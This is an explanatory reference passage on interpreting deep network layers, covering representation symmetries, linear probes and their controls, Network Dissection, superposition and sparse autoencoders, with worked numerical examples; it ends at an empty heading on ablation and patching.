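# Interpreting the layers of deep networks and comparing their representations across networks and datasets

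## What a layer's representation is and why it is hard to compare

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple numerical steps arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. These intermediate lists are the network's internal representations. They result from training, and their meaning is rarely obvious from the numbers.

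Researchers want to read and compare these representations partly because deep networks fail in unfamiliar ways. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, a post presenting a method for comparing layers, Raghu (2017) cited adversarial examples (inputs with small alterations that cause a wrong answer) and argued that more robust systems depend on interpreting the networks inside them. Researchers also compare representations to study how they change during training, how extra width or depth affects a network, and which networks to combine into an ensemble, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures.

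### Neurons, layers and random starts

A layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. For a whole layer, with x as the row of incoming numbers, W as the table of weights, b as the biases and σ as the fixed function, the outputs are

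h = σ(xW + b).

Training starts with random weights. An algorithm called gradient descent then repeatedly changes them by small amounts, in whatever direction lowers the network's error on a batch of examples. A number called the random seed usually fixes both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training with a different seed produces different weights, but often almost the same performance. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starts. The networks' first guesses were right on between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images. These accuracies don't show whether the four networks had reached the same solution internally or different ones that work equally well.

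### The activation matrix

To study a layer, a researcher runs the network on n inputs and records what the layer's p neurons put out. The record is a table X with one row per input and one column per neuron, the activation matrix. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also subtract each column's average first, so that every neuron has mean zero over the inputs, and most later work does something similar. Here is a very small activation matrix, for four inputs and two neurons:

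| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 0 | −1 |

A row holds the whole layer's response to one input. Row 3, for instance, is (0, 1). Rows are points in a space with one dimension per neuron, and it makes sense to ask how far apart two of them lie. A column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs; column 1 is (1, −1, 0, 0). Raghu gives the plain version: show a network 50 images, and each neuron yields 50 numbers. Measures of similarity differ a good deal in whether they work from the rows or from the columns. (Some papers print the table on its side, with neurons as rows.)

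Convolutional layers, the usual kind in image networks, require a further decision because the same neuron, or channel, repeats at every position in the image. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes two options. The first uses one row for each position in each image and one column per channel, which suits comparisons of the same layer in two networks. The second uses one row per image and one column for each combination of channel and position, which also works for layers at different depths. For example, the first layer in the networks of Li and colleagues has 96 channels at 55 × 55 positions. The first option gives 3,025 rows per image and 96 columns, while the second gives one row per image and 290,400 columns.

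A complete account of a neuron would be a table of its response to every possible input. Raghu and colleagues point out that this table would be infinite, and that the interesting question is how a neuron responds to a particular kind of data, such as natural images. They therefore define a neuron's representation as its responses over a finite set of inputs. A layer's representation likewise depends on which inputs are chosen. If a neuron in a language model is active only for Finnish text, and the chosen texts contain no Finnish, its column in the layer's table is all zeros, and the table doesn't show what the neuron responds to. To compare two networks, we must run both on the same inputs, so that each row refers to the same input in both tables. These comparison inputs need not come from either network's training data.

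### Why a neuron's position means nothing

The rows of two activation matrices thus correspond by construction, but the columns do not. If two neurons in a layer are swapped along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, every neuron in the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order, so the network gives the same output for every input. This is called permutation symmetry. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), which credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990, counts about 10^3498 equivalent orderings for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons, and about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The random seed alone determines which ordering a training run ends in.

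So neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another. Comparing the most prominent neurons does not solve the problem. Raghu plotted the two most active neurons from each of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The neurons showed no clear correspondence, although linear combinations of neurons from the two networks matched closely.

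Reordering is only the mildest case. Suppose the next layer multiplies X by its weights W. Replace X by XA, where A is any invertible p × p matrix, and replace W by A⁻¹W. The product is unchanged:

(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW.

Each neuron in XA can be a mixture of all the neurons in X, yet the next layer receives exactly what it received before. Kornblith and colleagues observe that such a change does not appear to alter how the network operates, which is a reason to want a similarity measure that ignores it. But they argue against ignoring all such changes.

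### Four classes of transformation

The argument about what to ignore turns on four classes of change to an activation matrix:

- A permutation reorders the columns.
- A rotation or reflection (an orthogonal transformation) replaces X by XQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix. It turns or mirrors the whole cloud of points and keeps every distance and angle between rows.
- Uniform scaling, also called isotropic scaling, multiplies every entry by the same positive number. Angles stay as they were, and all distances grow or shrink by one factor.
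- An invertible linear map replaces X by XA for any invertible A. It may stretch some directions and squeeze others, so in general neither distances nor angles survive.

Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is an invertible linear map. Uniform scaling is also an invertible linear map, but it is not orthogonal unless the factor is 1, because it changes lengths. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues also includes shifts, which add a constant to each column and can be removed by subtracting the column averages.

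A measure is invariant to a class of transformations if its value stays the same whenever such a transformation is applied to either representation. Kornblith and colleagues note that a measure invariant to both orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) and the separate scaling of each neuron is also invariant to every invertible linear map. The reason is that any invertible matrix factors into an orthogonal transformation, a scaling of each axis and another orthogonal transformation.

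### A running example

The four-row table above is X. Two altered copies of it will test each measure. Y is X rotated by 45 degrees, and Z is X with its first column multiplied by 10.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | (10, 0) |
| Input 2 | (−1, 0) | (−0.707, −0.707) | (−10, 0) |
| Input 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) | (0, 1) |
| Input 4 | (0, −1) | (0.707, −0.707) | (0, −1) |

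X and Y can be compared neuron by neuron by correlating their columns. The first column of X is (1, −1, 0, 0) and the first column of Y is (0.707, −0.707, −0.707, 0.707). Multiplying entry by entry and summing gives 1.414. Each column has length √2, so the correlation is 1.414 / 2 = 0.707. The other three pairs give 0.707 or −0.707, so no neuron of Y matches a neuron of X, and reordering the neurons doesn't help. Yet Y holds exactly the same information as X. For example, adding Y's two columns and multiplying by 0.707 recovers the first neuron of X exactly. The distances between inputs are also the same in X and Y.

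If we drop inputs 3 and 4 from the comparison but leave both networks unchanged, both columns of Y become (0.707, −0.707). Each then correlates perfectly with the first neuron of X, which becomes (1, −1).

Z also keeps all the information in X, since dividing its first column by 10 undoes the change. But Z changes the geometry. In X, inputs 1 and 2 are 2 apart, and so are inputs 3 and 4. In Z, the first pair is 20 apart and the second is still 2 apart. Whether X and Z are "the same" depends on the purpose of the comparison. Canonical correlation looks for the linear combinations of two layers' neurons that correlate best, so it suits someone who cares what a linear map could recover. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares layers by the inputs they place close together, which makes it better suited to someone who cares about distances.

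### What a real network can absorb

The algebra for XA shows that the next layer can undo any invertible map inserted in front of it, but not that the layer itself could have produced XA. A ReLU layer, for example, never outputs a negative number, and most rotations of its outputs would contain some. (X and Y above have negative entries, so they would have to come from a layer without ReLU.) Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear maps can pass through each kind of activation function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, collected such results for other components. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, did so for transformers, the design behind current language models.

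| Part of the network | Changes that the weights can absorb exactly | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Any invertible linear map | Zhao and colleagues |
| ReLU layer | Reordering, and a separate positive scale for each neuron | Godfrey and colleagues |
| Tanh layer | Reordering, and flipping a neuron's sign | Zhao and colleagues |
| GELU layer | Reordering | Theus and colleagues |
| Transformer's residual stream | One rotation or reflection throughout | Theus and colleagues |

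The residual stream is the vector to which each block of a transformer adds its output. Its axes can be rotated freely because the only nonlinear step along it is a normalisation that can be written to depend only on the vector's length, not its direction. In other layers, something in the architecture, such as an activation function, makes the neuron axes special. Such a layer is usually said to have a privileged basis, the term used in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study of how small networks store features.

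Experiments support this distinction. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) took a small image network with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, applied a random rotation just before a layer's activation function, froze that layer and retrained all the layers after it. They then repeated this for each following layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept their random initial weights.

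Separate training runs do not seem to settle on the same axes. Brown and colleagues also matched neurons between independently trained networks and found that the correlation hardly improved as the networks grew wider. *Soft Matching Distance*, also from 2023, reports alignment above chance across seeds and architectures. The two findings are compatible because the second uses randomly rotated axes as its baseline, and even slight agreement between the networks' own axes would beat that. For language models, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched neurons between a reference model and others over 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs, so the difference is probably real, but most of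 the agreement does not depend on the axes.

Networks that compute the same function can still look different under a measure that ignores all four classes of transformation. For example, adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged but adds a column to the layer's activation matrix, which changes the distances between inputs. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) added such neurons, and duplicated and rescaled others, to build networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs. They also found networks with different functions and highly correlated tables. Their proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, and they show that a preference for small weights can, under certain conditions, single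 out one geometry for each function. This result does not establish how close ordinary training comes to those conditions.

The rest of this reference considers three questions. What does a given layer compute? Do two layers compute the same thing if they are in different networks or were trained on different data? Would knowing either justify trust in the system, as people assume when they argue that certifying it for safety-critical use requires understanding its internals?

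## Reading a layer with probes and labelled neurons

"What a layer computes" can mean the information an observer can read out of it. Researchers mainly do this in two ways. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from all of a layer's activations at once. Network Dissection examines one neuron at a time and finds the labelled concept, such as "lamp" or "red", that best matches the parts of an image where the neuron is most active.

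### Linear probes

The usual probe is linear, and the procedure is short:

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing in the following steps changes its weights.
2. Run it on inputs with known labels for the property of interest, and record the layer's activation matrix.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from a row of the matrix, usually with a penalty on large weights (regularisation) to discourage memorising.
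4. Measure its accuracy on held-out inputs.
5. Repeat with a new classifier for each layer.

For a property with D possible values, the probe is

p = softmax(hW + b),

where h is a row of the activation matrix, W and b are the probe's own weights and biases, and softmax turns D numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Without the penalty, a linear probe does equally well on X, Y and Z from the running example, because its weights can undo any invertible linear map.

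Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In one experiment they took ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and fitted a probe for the same classes after each of its 16 blocks. The error fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last, with only one small rise. This is striking because training directly pushes only the last layer to be linearly readable. The comparison somewhat favours the deeper blocks, because Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to one number, which left 256 numbers at the first block and 2,048 at the last. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks with the same number of channels.

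A probe can score well even on an untrained layer. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful baseline.

### Present and accessible information

A deeper layer works only from the output of earlier ones, so it cannot contain more information about the input than they do. Yet probes on deeper layers do better. Alain and Bengio explain this by distinguishing how much information a layer contains from how easy that information is to use. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only in the photograph.

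The running example shows the difference. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are dogs, with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in X, and inputs 3 and 4 are cats, with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). All four rows differ, so the information is present, but no linear probe can separate the dogs from the cats. A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need w₁ + b > 0 and −w₁ + b > 0 to give both dogs positive scores, which together require b > 0. It would need w₂ + b < 0 and −w₂ + b < 0 to give both cats negative scores, which together require b < 0.

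Suppose the network has another layer with two ReLU neurons, one that receives the first column of X and one that receives its negative. The dogs become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both cats become (0, 0). A probe that checks whether the sum of the two numbers exceeds 0.5 classifies all four correctly. The new layer has lost information, since the cats are now identical, but it has made the difference between dogs and cats linearly accessible.

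### When the probe learns the task itself

A more flexible probe can overcome a linear probe's limits, but its accuracy is harder to attribute to the layer. If a layer's activations identify the input exactly, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them, whether or not the layer has made the task any easier.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared. These tags don't reflect grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real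 task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Layer | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1 | One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

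Replacing a linear probe with one that had 1,000 hidden neurons added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent with the real labels and 93.0 with random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

The table also shows that probes on layer 1 predict parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on layer 2, but with clearly lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely on the identity of the word, which is easier to recover there and strongly predicts its part of speech. A half-point difference in accuracy between two layers is therefore weak evidence about which one better represents grammar.

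One weakness of selectivity is that it assumes only the probe can be responsible for success on a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74.48 per cent on a random part-of-speech task, while other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The probe probably scored well because random tags attached to words are easy to learn from any layer in which word identity is easy to read. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the activations, which penalises complex probes.

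Later work has kept the idea of a control and fitted it to whatever shortcut seems most likely. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by reading the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat it by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another, measured in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. (Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.)

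Probes can also take a shortcut by relying on the wording of the prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes for harmful requests with a classifier given only the words of the prompt. On one test set the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher on the same measure, but on another the lead was as small as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. An auditor who saw only the probes' accuracy on the first set would overestimate them.

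### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

Even a selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information. Suppose the weights from neuron 2 in the running example to the next layer are all zero. A probe can still read from neuron 2 whether an input is number 3 or number 4, but the network's output does not depend on that neuron. In practice, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the network's task does not require.

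A researcher can make three separate claims about a property: the information is present in the layer, a linear map can extract it, and the network uses it. A successful linear probe supports the first two, provided the controls hold up. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, as the dogs and cats example shows. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) correctly separates these claims. Its probe on a model with 70 billion parameters predicted an unusual kind of response with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.866. The same probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller model that never gave such responses, because the prompts themselves carried part of the signal. The paper treats the difference between the two scores as evidence of presence only, and tests for use by changing the activations and observing the output, a method called intervention.

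### Which layers of a language model are easiest to read

Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method's shortcomings, that probing became one of the main ways to analyse language models. Alain and Bengio's steadily rising curve does not hold for these models. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the activations of every layer in several language models as summaries of texts, and tested them on 32 tasks such as classifying, clustering and ranking. Some middle layer beat the last one in nearly every task, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often about half-way through. They attribute this to the last layer becoming too specialised in its training task, which for most of these models is predicting the next word.

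A model has many middle layers but only one last layer, so the best middle layer has more chances to score higher by luck. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on language and vision models, and probed eight points inside each transformer block instead of only its output. For language models, always probing a normalisation step 60 per cent of the way through the model gave, on average, 86 per cent of the gain available from searching every location. Using a single location for all models and tasks leaves much less room for luck, although they chose that location after seeing the results.

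Other recent results are less clear-cut. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores rise from the early to the middle layers, dip, and recover near the top. In models built to summarise texts, scores typically peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a model needs an external tool to answer. Probes on the middle layer did better than probes on the last layer in four of six models and worse in two, and no difference exceeded 0.03 in AUROC. The last layer of a language model often seems not to be the best one to read, and the middle layer is only a good first guess.

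Skean and colleagues concluded that language models peak in their middle layers, unlike image classifiers, because they are trained to predict the next item. They found that four kinds of vision transformer improved all the way to the last layer on ImageNet, while one trained to predict the next patch of an image peaked in the middle. Tests by Odonnat and colleagues cast some doubt on this explanation. Middle layers also beat the last in other vision models when the images were far from the training data, such as the quick line drawings in the Quickdraw collection. When they trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption grew worse. Part of the difference between language models and image classifiers may therefore depend on how closely the probe's task resembles the network's original one.

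### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

To be reliable, a probe must work on inputs unlike those used to fit it. Several groups tested this in 2026, and the results were mixed at best.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in a language model with 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other sentences of that form. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost without exception. A probe that only detected whether a city and a country belong together would fail in this way. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms well. The scores on affirmative sentences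 alone could not distinguish the layers where the probe had found something like truth from those where it had not.

Broader tests show smaller drops. *TriLens* (2026) compares three detectors of false statements by language models, each trained on one of four datasets and tested on the others. The best detector's score fell from 0.907 on its own dataset to 0.848 on the others, and the worst detector's fell from 0.778 to 0.678. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for the proficiency of language learners lost 37.9 per cent of their performance on unfamiliar collections of essays, apparently because they relied on topic and language. By contrast, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports a probe for eventual correctness that transferred between school-level and olympiad mathematics with little loss. Much of this variation probably depends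 on how different the datasets are. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes held up reasonably well on new datasets within a subject, but not consistently across subjects.

When a probe fails on new inputs, the layer usually still contains the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that probes for a model's uncertainty fail on new tasks, while a new linear probe trained on the new task still does well. The direction that encodes the information changes, or at least the direction that the probe learns does. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth and falsehood, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a shared direction existed that the narrow training set did not lead to.

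This suggests restricting probes to part of the activation space. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) limited deception probes to a few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A language model chose the components by judging whether the inputs at each component's two extremes differed in honesty. This closed 78 per cent of the gap to a reference that transferred much better on one deception test, but only 25 per cent on another.

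### Labelling single neurons

A linear probe can combine a layer's neurons in any proportion, so its success shows nothing about what any single neuron does. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set out to label neurons one at a time in image networks. They assembled a collection of images in which people or software had marked the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each neuron (a channel, in a convolutional layer), the method then runs as follows:

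1. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every image.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and keep the pixels above the threshold. These form the neuron's mask.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that lie in both the mask and the concept's region by the number that lie in either, counting over all relevant images. The result is the intersection over union (IoU).
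5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, if it is above 0.04.

Two images of 16 pixels each can illustrate the calculation, though with so few pixels the threshold has to be much looser than 0.5 per cent. In image A the mask covers 4 pixels and a lamp covers 6, with 3 in common. In image B the mask covers 2 pixels and a cat covers 5, with 1 in common. For "lamp", the intersection is 3. The union is 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 pixels in image A plus the 2 masked pixels in image B, so the IoU is 3/9 = 0.33. For "cat", the intersection is 1 and the union is 4 + (2 + 5 − 1) = 10, so the IoU is 0.1. Both pass the cut-off, and the neuron gets the label "lamp" because its IoU is higher.

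The cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks because the mask is small by design. If a concept covers 5 per cent of all pixels, a mask that covers 0.5 per cent can't score above 0.1, even when it lies wholly inside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of labelled neurons but not the ranking of networks.

To check the labels, they asked human raters about AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, in a version trained to recognise places. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, broke the results down by type of concept:

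| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable to raters | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – part of an object | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
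| Automatic label judged apt | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
| Human-written label judged apt | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

In the first layer, 55 of the 57 interpretable neurons respond to colours or textures, and in the last layer, 114 of the 194 respond to objects. The automatic labels are noticeably worse than the human ones in every layer, and worst in the first. What neurons respond to also depends on the training task. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no neurons for colours, presumably because its inputs had none.

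Bau and colleagues then tested whether individual neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the layer do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of the last convolutional layer and repeated the labelling. The number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80 per cent. The rotation removed no information, and Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the network could still use the rotated outputs. After they retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it. Retraining could succeed here, unlike in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, because the rotated outputs went directly into a layer whose weights could undo the rotation, with no activation function in between.

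The experiment is good evidence that neurons in this kind of network match human concepts far more often than random directions do. But a label is based only on the strongest 0.5 per cent of a neuron's activations, and a neuron that responds to something outside the list of concepts gets a poor label or none. The label also does not show that the network uses the neuron to recognise that concept. Bau and colleagues also expected some concepts to correspond to combinations of neurons. A search through single neurons will miss these combinations, which sparse autoencoders, a later method, are designed to find.

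## Splitting a layer into features and testing them by intervention

Many neurons respond to several different things, so the single label that Network Dissection gives each neuron can't fully describe them. For example, one neuron in a language model may respond strongly to academic citations, Korean text and web requests. A leading explanation is superposition, which means that a layer can hold more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction in the activation space. A layer with p neurons has at most p directions at right angles to one another, but if p is large, it has far more that are almost at right angles, and these interfere with one another only slightly.

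### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must keep track of three properties of a text: whether it is in French, contains computer code or is about sport. The layer can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| Sport | −0.5 | −0.866 |

Neither neuron has a clear label. Neuron 2 rises for code and falls for sport, and neuron 1 responds to all three features.

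When several features are active, their rows add up to give the layer's activation h. We read a feature from h by multiplying h by the feature's direction entry by entry, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. If only French is active, h is (1, 0). The totals are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. For French text with code in it, h is (0.5, 0.866) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half their strength. If all three features are active, the directions cancel out, h is (0, 0) and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

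*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small trained networks store features this way. One of its networks calculated absolute values, which showed that a network can also compute with features in superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), toy networks with 1,000 possible features represented the more frequent ones better. Most features had a direction of length close to 1 or 0, so the network either stored a feature or largely ignored it. Changing the weight decay, a pressure towards small weights during training, changed the degree of superposition.

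### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn them from a large collection of the layer's activations. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h, with p numbers, into a longer list f of m feature strengths, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(hE + c)

ĥ = fD + d

E and D are tables of learned weights, and c and d are learned constants. Each row of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these to lower the average of

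‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. The rows of D are usually fixed to length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging D.

The two-neuron layer shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the SAE has found the three correct directions, d is zero, λ is 0.1 and h is (1, 0). Strengths of (1, 0, 0) rebuild h exactly, but so do strengths of (2, 1, 1), because twice the French direction plus the code and sport directions also equals (1, 0). The reconstruction error is zero in both cases. With the penalty, the first has a loss of 0.1 and the second a loss of 0.4, so training favours the answer with French alone.

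The penalty also tends to make this kind of SAE understate how active its features are. Strengths of (0.95, 0, 0) give a reconstruction error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, for a total loss of 0.0975, which is lower than the loss for the correct answer. Some later designs drop this penalty. TopK SAEs, for example, keep only the k strongest features for each activation and set the rest to zero.

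The SAE provides a direction for each feature but no label. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most, and a person or a language model describes what those passages have in common. A good description should also let them predict which new passages will activate the feature. These labels have the same weakness as those of Network Dissection, because they are based on the strongest activations, which may not be typical of the rest.

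In 2024 a team at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to a very large model, training SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of the commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages.

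### Whether SAEs find the right features

No one has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an SAE's, so most evaluations have measured how well the SAE rebuilds activations and how few features it needs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives reason to doubt such measures. On artificial activations made from known features, most of the SAE designs it tested recovered fewer than 10 per cent of those features. The paper also compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were random. On tests of interpretability, probing and editing the model's behaviour, the two kinds scored within 0.03 of each other. An SAE can therefore do well on these tests without having found the features the network uses. The benchmarks need controls too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) provides SAEs with random or scrambled weights,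 which a sound benchmark should rank low, and a perfect SAE built from the true features.

Researchers can also test whether SAEs help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on probing. They collected 113 tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and recorded the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last word-piece of each text. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two answers. The ordinary probes used the activations themselves, with five methods ranging from logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to small neural networks.

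Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who picks a method by its score on validation data and then uses it on new data. This avoids comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary one on the test data, which would favour whichever type of probe had more attempts. They ran the procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. When SAE probes were included, the practitioner picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

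They expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be harder to mislead. SAEs did not improve results on average with as few as two training examples, or with up to 95 per cent of the examples in one class. When up to half of the training labels were random, a single SAE probe was no better than logistic regression. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

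The features' labels helped explain the last result. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, the eight features that differed most included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the feature that a language model judged most relevant, AUROC on the altered data rose by 0.024, and on a second task it rose by 0.052. Some of the weakness therefore came from irrelevant features that happened to match the training labels.

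Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reached a similar result on a safety task in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. They tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in requests unlike the training examples. The SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team made further work on SAEs a lower priority.

One of several replies to these results is that both experiments really tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few meaningful concepts. On this view, there was never a strong reason to expect that it would, so the failure counts little against SAEs in particular. I find this only partly convincing, because Kantamneni and colleagues gave a reason to expect it before running the test.

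Another reply is that a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, whereas an SAE can bring up concepts that nobody thought to look for. The negative results don't rule out that use. Kantamneni and colleagues also list a few successes. In one, when labelled data were scarce, switching off SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). But they point out that each success is a single case, and that simple baselines matched SAEs at finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, some later form of SAE may prove useful even if current ones are not. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the further problem that SAEs can behave alike without containing the same features.

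### Ablation, patching and steering

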